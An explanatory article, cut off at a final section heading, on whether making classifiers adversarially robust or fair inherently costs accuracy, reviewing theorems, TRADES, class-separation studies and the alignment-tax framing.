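# Does making a model robust or fair have to make it less accurate? Lessons for judging the cost of AI safety measures

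## What it means for robustness or fairness to cost accuracy

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy when their developers also require something else, such as robustness or fairness. An image-recognition model that resists deliberate tampering usually makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs than one without that protection. A lending model that must approve two groups of applicants at equal rates may predict repayment less well than one without that rule. Researchers dispute whether the task itself makes the loss unavoidable for every possible model or whether the loss results from the methods used so far. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the loss is "an inherent trait of the data distribution itself". *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) suggests that in practice the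 loss might instead come from the structure of current models. In fairness research, the loss has appeared in so many fields that people came to assume it was inherent, according to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026).

Whether a safety measure has to make a model less capable determines what anyone can do about the loss. Safety training can lower a language model's general ability. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it as the model's score on general tests before the training minus its score after. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI safety, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses: get companies and governments to pay the tax, or do the technical work that reduces it. Technical work can only help if better methods would avoid the loss. If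 the loss is built into the task, somebody has to decide whether the safety is worth it. The size of the loss also affects adoption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to take up safety techniques that reduce capability only slightly and are easy to implement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence calls for measuring safety and usefulness together and does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss.

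### Accuracy and robustness

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "frog" or "truck". Its standard accuracy, also called "clean accuracy", is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. For example, a classifier that labels 9,400 of 10,000 such photographs correctly has a standard accuracy of 94%.

Most of the robustness debate is based on two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them kept for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The most commonly used part of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

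An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the classifier err. For example, an attacker might shift the colours of a frog photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier returns "truck". Researchers cap the change with a number called the perturbation size, or epsilon. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust image models, which uses an epsilon of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet when it limits the change to each pixel. Since a pixel's red, green and blue values conventionally run from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most eight steps. The limits are this small so that the true label should stay the same. If an attacker could repaint the frog as a truck, "truck" would be the correct answer and would not show a flaw in the classifier.

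Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly even after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right, but small changes could make it misclassify 35 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 55%. Nobody can compute this number exactly for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the photographs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors.

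The accuracy lost to robustness is the standard accuracy that a developer gives up by using a robust model instead of an ordinary one. The gap between one model's standard and robust accuracy doesn't measure this loss, because a model's robust accuracy can never exceed its standard accuracy when the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the current model, so that it learns to resist such changes. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the average of a loss L(x, y; θ) as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output for the input x departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts the worst allowed perturbation, δ, inside that average:

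minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest value of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ within the limit epsilon ]

In practice, as Tsipras and colleagues describe it, the procedure alternates between searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most and updating the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. If a network mistakes an altered picture of a frog for a truck, it trains on that picture with the label "frog".

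### Fairness and the best possible classifier

Fairness has many competing definitions. Two of the most common compare how often a classifier gives each group a positive prediction, such as "approve the loan". *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses both.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. A lender meets it by approving, for example, half the applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires that people who merit a positive prediction receive it at the same rate in each group. A lender meets it if, for example, it approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. Demographic parity doesn't limit mistakes within a group, so a lender could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Equal opportunity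 rules out much of that. Developers usually allow some difference in rates between the groups, such as two percentage points.

How much accuracy a model loses under such a rule depends on how accurate it could be without the rule. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one we could build if we fully knew the data distribution, which is how often each combination of input and label occurs. It has the lowest possible error on that distribution. With two classes, it predicts "positive" whenever the probability of a positive label, given the input, is at least one half. If 70 of every 100 applicants with identical files repay their loans, it approves all 100 and is wrong about 30. No other classifier does better on those files, because nothing in them separates the 70 from the 30. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes such error as irreducible noise and contrasts it with errors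 from modelling choices, which better modelling could in principle reduce.

### The achieved and the attainable frontier

A developer who needs a model to be accurate and robust has to compare models on both accuracy and robustness scores. The four models below are invented.

| Model | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 95% | 5% |
| B | Adversarial, small perturbations | 90% | 45% |
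| C | Adversarial, larger perturbations | 85% | 55% |
| D | Adversarial, with far more data and a larger network | 92% | 60% |

Suppose only models A, B and C exist. Among them, each gain in robust accuracy comes with a loss of standard accuracy, and the step from B to C looks like an exchange rate, five points of one for ten points of the other. Then somebody trains D, which beats B and C on both scores. The exchange rate described only the three models that had already been trained.

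Before D, models A, B and C formed the achieved frontier, the best combinations of the two goals that existing models had reached. D moves that frontier, which now consists of A and D and still slopes downward. The attainable frontier is the set of best combinations that any model could reach on the given data distribution, and the table doesn't show where it is. Some model might be able to score 95% and 70%, or it might be impossible to improve on D.

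The same distinction applies to fairness. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, define the frontier as the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under chosen fairness constraints, given unlimited data and computing power. They attribute any gap between a real model and that limit to the way its developers built it. Smith and colleagues point out that if two goals do not conflict, the frontier shrinks to a single point, at which one model is best on both. A model well short of the frontier can improve on both goals whether or not they conflict, so a period of joint improvement does not prove that they never will.

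The intrinsic cost is the loss of accuracy that belongs to the task itself and remains on the attainable frontier, whatever the method or amount of data. The removable cost is the loss that better methods, larger models or more data would eliminate. Suppose the highest standard accuracy any model could reach is 95%, or 94% if its robust accuracy must be at least 60%. Then one point of model D's measured three-point cost against model A is intrinsic, and the other two are removable.

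That split is correct only if A is as accurate as an ordinary model can be. If better ordinary training could reach 97%, the intrinsic cost would be three points instead of one, even though the numbers in the table would be the same. So a measured cost can understate the intrinsic cost as well as overstate it.

### Four sources of a measured cost

Making a model robust or fair can lower its measured accuracy because the goals conflict with accuracy in the data distribution itself, because the model class is too limited, because the data or training is inadequate, or because accuracy is scored against the wrong labels or baseline. The loss is intrinsic only in the first case.

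Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, is the simplest example of such a conflict. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 40% in group B. A perfect classifier approves exactly the applicants who would repay. It satisfies equal opportunity, because it approves everyone who would repay in both groups, but its approval rates differ by 20 points. If the lender must approve 50% of each group, it has to reject at least ten of every hundred applicants in group A who would have repaid, and approve at least ten of every hundred in group B who would not. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% at best. A different shared approval rate would do no better. At 60%, for example, the lender can avoid errors in group A, but the errors in group B double. More data or a larger network cannot recover the ten points, because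 the loss follows from the two repayment rates.

When predictions are uncertain, the loss in accuracy comes from moving the cut-off for approval. Sharma and colleagues build on an earlier result that the most accurate classifier under either fairness requirement still approves people whose probability is above a cut-off, but moves that cut-off away from one half by an amount that depends on the group. Every applicant whose probability lies between one half and the new cut-off then gets the decision that is more likely to be wrong. Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. For the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, the Bayes-optimal classifier is not robust.

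If robustness reduces accuracy only because the model class is too limited, a broader class can remove the loss, though the measured loss can look the same as an unavoidable one. In a small example from Nakkiran, each input is a long list of entries, every one either +1 or −1, and each entry matches the label with a probability of 51%. Adding up the entries and taking the sign of the total predicts the label very well. With 100,000 entries, about 51,000 agree with the label and 49,000 disagree, so the total is about 2,000 in the correct direction, and chance almost never reverses it. But an attacker who may shift every entry by one half can move the total by 50,000 and reverse it. Nakkiran proves that every classifier based on a weighted sum has a weakness of this kind, and that among the simplest of them, higher standard accuracy brings lower robustness. The trade-off comes from relying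 on weighted sums, since a classifier that first rounds each entry back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and loses no accuracy.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that an accuracy loss caused by a limited model class persists even with infinite data, just as one caused by the data distribution does. A gap that remains as the dataset grows is therefore weak evidence that the loss is intrinsic. Nakkiran also constructs a task for which a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists but needs a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The loss in that task is removable by definition, but no computer could remove it for large inputs.

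Accuracy lost to inadequate data or training can also be recovered. A lender with 50,000 past files from one group and 400 from another will predict less well for the smaller group, and forcing equal treatment onto that model may only make it worse for the larger one. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argue in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that unfairness from small samples or unmeasured variables should be addressed by collecting data rather than by constraining the model. The right remedy depends on the cause, though. Wang and colleagues observe that more data about a group will not help if the model class represents that group badly, but that if the group's records have many missing entries, collecting data helps more than using a more complex model.

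Suppose a lender records only income, which predicts repayment well in group A but poorly in group B, where rent history would be a better predictor. The resulting loss of accuracy from making the model fair is intrinsic to the data distribution as recorded, because no classifier can use a variable that is absent. The lender can still remove it by asking for rent history, which changes the distribution and so the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness. "Intrinsic" therefore always means intrinsic to a particular set of recorded variables and a particular definition of the goal, and a proof that no model can do better on one dataset does not rule out doing better with a different dataset.

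Finally, accuracy can appear to fall because the labels used to measure it are wrong. Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. If loan officers used to record sound applicants from group B as bad risks, a fairer model that approves such applicants is marked wrong each time, so its measured accuracy falls even though its decisions improve. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that researchers rarely have true labels in the fields where fairness matters, yet commonly treat the recorded ones as true when they calculate the trade-off. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) shows that a classifier can give up accuracy for fairness on a given dataset and still be both fair and optimally accurate on an ideal one. Strictly speaking, this cost is neither intrinsic nor removable,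 because correcting the labels changes the model's score without changing the model.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. Papers on robust models usually report the robust model's standard and robust accuracy but rarely the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, as Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench*. That ordinary model could be the best in existence, the best from the same year, or one with the same architecture (network design). A robust model with a standard accuracy of 88% is seven points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same design at 95%, and eleven points less accurate than one with a stronger design at 99%. The seven-point gap isolates the effect of robust training, but a company choosing between the robust model and the stronger ordinary one would want to know the eleven-point gap.

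## A proof that robustness can cost accuracy

The best-known proof that robustness can inherently reduce accuracy grew out of an unexpected experimental result. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with all the training data, standard accuracy fell as the perturbation size used in adversarial training rose. Researchers at the time commonly saw adversarial training as an extreme form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images so that a model learns to ignore irrelevant changes. On that view, training on the most confusing copies should have helped with ordinary images too. It did help when training sets were small, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the benefit shrank as the training sets grew and eventually reversed.

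On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%. The adversarially trained networks compared with it as follows.

| Perturbation size | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

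At a perturbation size of 8/255, robust training lowered this network's standard accuracy by almost 13 points. One possible cause was that the robust model had trained only on altered images. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each training batch ordinary images, standard accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%, so the tradeoff remained. On MNIST, robust training lowered standard accuracy by only about two points, even at the largest perturbation size in the comparison.

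Better methods might entirely remove these measured losses in accuracy. To show that such a loss could be unavoidable, Tsipras and colleagues needed a task simple enough to work out what the best possible classifier could do.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their artificial task, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A classifier has to work out the label from d + 1 numbers, called features:

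- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features, x₂ to x_{d+1}, comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, independently of the others.

With p = 0.95, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The shift η (eta) is small, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. If η = 0.03, the weak feature's sign matches the label 51.2% of the time.

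The weak features are much more useful together. If there are 10,000 of them, their average still leans towards the label by 0.03, but most of the random variation cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The lean is therefore three standard deviations, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

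Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. The attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06 away from the true label, so their average is centred 0.03, or three standard deviations, on the wrong side of zero. The averaging classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the strong feature's sign, because it can only move the feature from 1 to 0.94. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak features non-robust.

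The size of the attack matters a lot. An attacker limited to changes of 0.01 could only reduce the lean from 0.03 to 0.02, which is still two standard deviations on the correct side. The averaging classifier would have a robust accuracy of about 97.7%, so a developer would have little reason to give up that classifier.

### The theorem

A cleverer classifier might combine the strong and weak features and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, then against an attacker with ε of at least 2η:

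robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

The proof relies on the fact that shifting the weak features of a +1 input by exactly 2η gives them the same distribution as those of an unaltered −1 input, and vice versa. If p = 0.95, the strong feature is correct for 95% of inputs. After the attack, the strong feature of these inputs still points to the true label, but the weak features point to the opposite one. Some unaltered inputs with the opposite label look the same because their strong feature happens to be wrong. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so any answer it gives is right in one case and wrong in the other.

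Suppose the classifier has a standard accuracy of 99%, so it errs on at most 1% of unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of these inputs, so the classifier errs on at most a fifth of that group. It can then be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, which limits its accuracy on them to 19% of the total. The other 5% of attacked inputs cannot raise this limit. They look like unaltered inputs on which both kinds of feature are correct, and the classifier could only get them right by making mistakes on that group, which makes up 95% of unaltered inputs.

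At a standard accuracy of 96%, the same calculation gives a maximum robust accuracy of 76%. Each extra point of standard accuracy lowers this limit by 19 points, reaching zero at 100%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures, which is exactly the limit for a standard accuracy of 95%.

The points in between are almost exactly attainable too. When the strong feature and the average of the weak ones disagree, a classifier could follow the average in a random fifth of cases and the strong feature in the rest. It would have about 96% standard accuracy and 76% robust accuracy. So for this task we know roughly where the frontier lies, and reaching 95% robust accuracy unavoidably lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

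All of that loss of accuracy comes from the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use the strong feature alone and score 100% on both measures.

### Why more data does not help

The theorem limits every possible classifier, including the Bayes-optimal one, so no amount of training data can get around it.

Robust learning can also be hard because data is limited. Tsipras and colleagues contrast their task with one that Schmidt and colleagues analysed in 2018. In that task, a robust model needs far more examples than an ordinary one, but with unlimited data a classifier can be both robust and accurate.

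*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares the test loss of robust and ordinary training for a simple classifier on normally distributed features. If the attacker can move each feature by more than the distance between its mean and zero, the difference in loss keeps growing as the dataset grows. If the attacker is weaker, the difference first grows and later shrinks towards zero. The loss is linear in the model's output, so the result does not translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

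A more complex model doesn't help with Tsipras and colleagues' task either. Rounding undid the attack in Nakkiran's example, but it fails here because the weak features can take any value, and the attack gives them exactly the distribution of the other class.

Ordinary training also fails to find the classifier that scores 95% on both measures. In a second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues consider a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, on a version of the task with slightly larger shifts. Ordinary training gives the classifier a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training stops it from using the weak features, and both accuracies then equal p. At p = 0.95, this lowers standard accuracy by more than four percentage points and raises robust accuracy by about 94.

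### TRADES and the choice of a compromise

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the compromise into a setting that developers can adjust. They start from an equation that holds for every classifier:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within epsilon of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. An attacker can push these inputs across the boundary. A model with a standard accuracy of 88% and a robust accuracy of 49% has an ordinary error of 12% and a boundary error of 39%.

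The equation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If the classes lie far apart, a developer can reduce boundary error without adding ordinary errors by moving the boundary into the empty space between them. Zhang and colleagues use a toy task to show how accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width epsilon. A classifier that follows the strips makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50% each. The example is extreme, because pushing an input into the next strip changes its true label, which the limit on perturbation size is supposed to prevent.

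Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of the following quantity over the training data:

L(f(x), y) + β × [ the largest value of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within epsilon of x ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and L is a loss that grows with the difference between its two arguments. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any change that an attack causes in the output, even if the original answer was wrong. The developer chooses the weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ.

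On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of about 8/255, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points, so the model lost more standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gained.

Those figures describe one method and one network, and TRADES improved on earlier methods. With a larger network and β = 1, it had a standard accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14%, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the leading earlier form of adversarial training against the same type of attack. A developer can adjust β to choose a point on the achieved frontier, but this doesn't show how far the attainable frontier lies beyond it.

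### A trade-off in transformers with unlimited data

The trade-off also appears in simpler distributions than the unusual mixture of features that Tsipras and colleagues chose. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) worked out the best robust classifiers for two or three classes with normally distributed inputs. They found a trade-off that grows when some classes are more common than others.

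*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extended the result to a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its prompt and classifies one further input, which an attacker may have altered. The inputs in each of the two classes are normally distributed around a centre, and the two centres are mirror images.

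The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its shift divided by its variance, so a tiny but very consistent shift gets a large weight. The best robust classifier adds a constant to every variance before dividing, and the constant grows with the strength of the attack. This reduces the weight on small, consistent shifts, which are the easiest for an attacker to reverse.

For example, suppose one feature has class centres at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has centres at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best ordinary classifier gives the second feature 40 times the weight of the first and has a standard accuracy of 98.7%. If an attacker can move the input a total distance of 0.51, this classifier's robust accuracy is practically zero. The best robust classifier gives the first feature five times the weight of the second. Its robust accuracy is 69.1%, but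 its standard accuracy is only 84.6%.

Kumano proves that the loss of standard accuracy remains even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples in each prompt. The loss disappears if every direction that separates the classes has the same variance, because adding the constant then scales all the weights equally.

Kumano tested more realistic transformers on two-class image tasks, with classes that the models had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The proof does not cover these image tasks, so the accuracy losses might still be avoidable.

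A different result from the same month limits the effect of a weak attacker. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes whose probabilities vary smoothly, and they allow any form of classifier. They prove that the distance between the best robust decision boundary and the Bayes-optimal one is at most proportional to the square root of epsilon, or to epsilon itself if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth enough.

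This is compatible with the 2018 theorem. The theorem's proof covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones, and its strong feature takes only two values instead of varying smoothly. The bound that Morris and colleagues prove also loosens as the number of input dimensions grows, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A slight shift in the boundary can still change how many inputs are classified if they lie close to it.

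### From the artificial task to real images

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off exists for their artificial distribution. They wrote only that their analysis "potentially explains" the accuracy losses on real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the theorem only as a statement that distributions with such a trade-off exist.

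Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for the conjecture when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and gradually added weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness, as the weak features do in the artificial task. But linear classifiers are limited, and a more flexible model might avoid the conflict.

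*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that real images contain useful non-robust features. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for random guessing.

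In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. The new model still scored 43.7%. It must have learned from patterns too faint for people to notice, and those patterns must also help to classify ordinary images.

However, non-robust features do not explain every successful attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that many small perturbations exploit quirks of one trained network and have little effect on other networks trained the same way. Removing such a quirk need not reduce accuracy, because the quirk doesn't help predict the label.

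Crawford and colleagues also repeated a 2019 experiment that tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the filtered images still contained non-robust features. If so, we cannot learn from the experiment how accurate a model could be without those features.

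People are a counterexample to the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict, since they recognise objects well and tiny changes to pixels rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some image benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, current models might depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when robust training removes those features. In that case, future models could in principle avoid the loss.

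Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on whether the robust features of an image are enough to identify it. In the artificial task they are not, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the 2018 theorem, describe a similar task in which they are enough. Ordinary training on that task produces an accurate classifier that an attacker can easily fool, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Both tasks contain useful non-robust features, so finding such features in photographs does not show which task photographs resemble. Later researchers instead measured how far apart the image classes lie.

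## Whether real image data meet the conditions of the proof

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem assumes that two classes overlap enough for an attacked input from one to look exactly like an unaltered input from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in four standard image collections lie well apart. They concluded that the training methods, not the images themselves, cause the loss of accuracy in robust training.

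### How far apart the classes lie

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit on the attacker's perturbation is measured the same way. If images from different classes are always more than twice this limit apart, no attacker can turn two of them into the same picture.

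They then looked for the two closest images with different labels in each collection. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet.

| Collection | Perturbation size | Distance needed | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
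| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A minimum distance of 0.212 means that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value. The usual attacker can change each value by at most eight steps.

Yang and colleagues set aside a few images to get these figures. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 examples because one image appeared twice, labelled "1" and "5", and another was clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images were very noisy. No classifier can be right about both copies of an image with conflicting labels, but so few cases have almost no effect on accuracy.

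### Why separation allows both accuracy and robustness

If the classes are separated, a simple rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The rule assigns each input to the class with the nearest image, counting every image that each class could ever contain.

Suppose the classes are 0.212 apart and the input is an unaltered picture of a frog. Its distance to the frog class is 0, because it belongs to that class, and its distance to every other class is at least 0.212. If an attacker changes the picture by up to 0.031, its distance to any class changes by at most 0.031. The altered picture is therefore at most 0.031 from the frog class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the rule still classifies it as a frog. The same reasoning works for every input and for any attack smaller than 0.106, half the distance between the classes.

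In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the distance between the classes is zero, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves, which have no endpoints, so any combination of features can occur with either label. Their theorem also assumes an attacker strong enough to make the weak features look like those of the opposite class. In the four image collections, however, an attacker with the usual limit cannot turn an image into one from another class.

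### Why trained networks still fall short

Robustly trained networks do well on their training images and much worse on new ones. In the results below, Yang and colleagues used TRADES with its adjustable weight on robustness, β, set to 3.

| Collection and training | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
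|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 99.8% | 85.6% | 94.3% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with dropout | 99.0% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 100.0% | 95.9% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 99.3% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 54.4% |
| SVHN, TRADES with dropout | 94.6% | 94.1% | 70.3% | 62.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network resisted attacks on 94% of its training images but only 47% of the test images. Adversarial training gave similar results, with 93% and 44%. The networks were evidently large enough to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but they did not generalise well to new ones.

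Yang and colleagues also considered whether the networks' outputs changed too sharply as the input changed. Robust training had already made the outputs much smoother. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 426 on the study's measure of sharpness, and the TRADES network scored 22. Doubling β to 6 reduced the TRADES score to 13 but also lowered standard accuracy by about one point, so more smoothness alone did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

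They then tried dropout, a common way to improve generalisation. It switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network cannot depend too much on any one part. On SVHN, dropout raised the TRADES network's standard accuracy by more than two points and its robust accuracy by eight. It also raised the ordinarily trained network's standard accuracy slightly, to 96.7%, so the gap in standard accuracy between the two networks fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the gap fell only from 8.3 to 7.4 points. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved standard accuracy but slightly reduced robust accuracy.

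These gains only partly support the diagnosis. Dropout narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between SVHN training and test images by 25 points, but 17 of those points came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. A stronger attack also reduced the SVHN network's robust accuracy from 62.4% to 57.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### What a finite sample can show

The proof assumes that every image that could occur is far from every image of another class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the collections. They acknowledge this, and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because the test sets contain none.

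Separation in a sample implies little, as one of the paper's own checks shows. When the CIFAR-10 images were given random labels, the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, twice the distance needed. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those 50,000 images, even though nobody could predict the label of a new image. Images with thousands of colour values almost always differ a lot in at least one of them, whatever they show.

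The average distances lead to the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 test image is on average 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class with the real labels, and 0.475 with random labels. The nearest image of another class is therefore hardly further away than the nearest image of any kind, so pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. The rule in the proof avoids this problem only because it uses every possible image of each class.

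Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images themselves, and these reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network design can therefore represent a robust and accurate classifier for a given set of images, though the same network may not work on other images.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the full classes do overlap, because taking a photograph loses information. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, so either label will sometimes be wrong. They treat robustness as blurring each class over the region that an attacker can reach, and they prove that blurring cannot lower the smallest possible error. But if the classes are more than twice the perturbation size apart, the blurred classes still do not touch and the smallest possible error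 stays at zero. The argument therefore also depends on how far apart the classes are in the full distribution.

Zhang and Sun estimated the overlap by reconstructing the distribution of each CIFAR-10 class from its images. This gave a ceiling of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed attack would succeed. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%. But their method spreads some probability around each known image, and the estimated overlap depends on how widely it is spread. The ceiling is also very uncertain because each image has 3,072 colour values and each class has only a few thousand images.

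If the classes do overlap, making a model robust may unavoidably reduce its accuracy, but the reduction could be small. Morris and colleagues assume that both labels can occur near the boundary, so their analysis covers overlapping classes. They give an upper limit on how far the best robust boundary can lie from the Bayes-optimal one. The limit is looser for boundaries with corners, because a robust classifier tends to round them off.

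This limit on distance also matters for accuracy. Right next to the Bayes-optimal boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one reduces accuracy only slightly. If a smooth boundary shifts half as far, about half as many inputs change sides and the average loss on each is about half as large, so the total loss of accuracy is about a quarter as large.

This reassurance applies only to attacks that are small relative to the separation between classes. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows that even when every input's label is certain, allowing perturbations slightly too large for that separation can greatly change which classifier is best.

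### A robust classifier can exist and be impossible to learn

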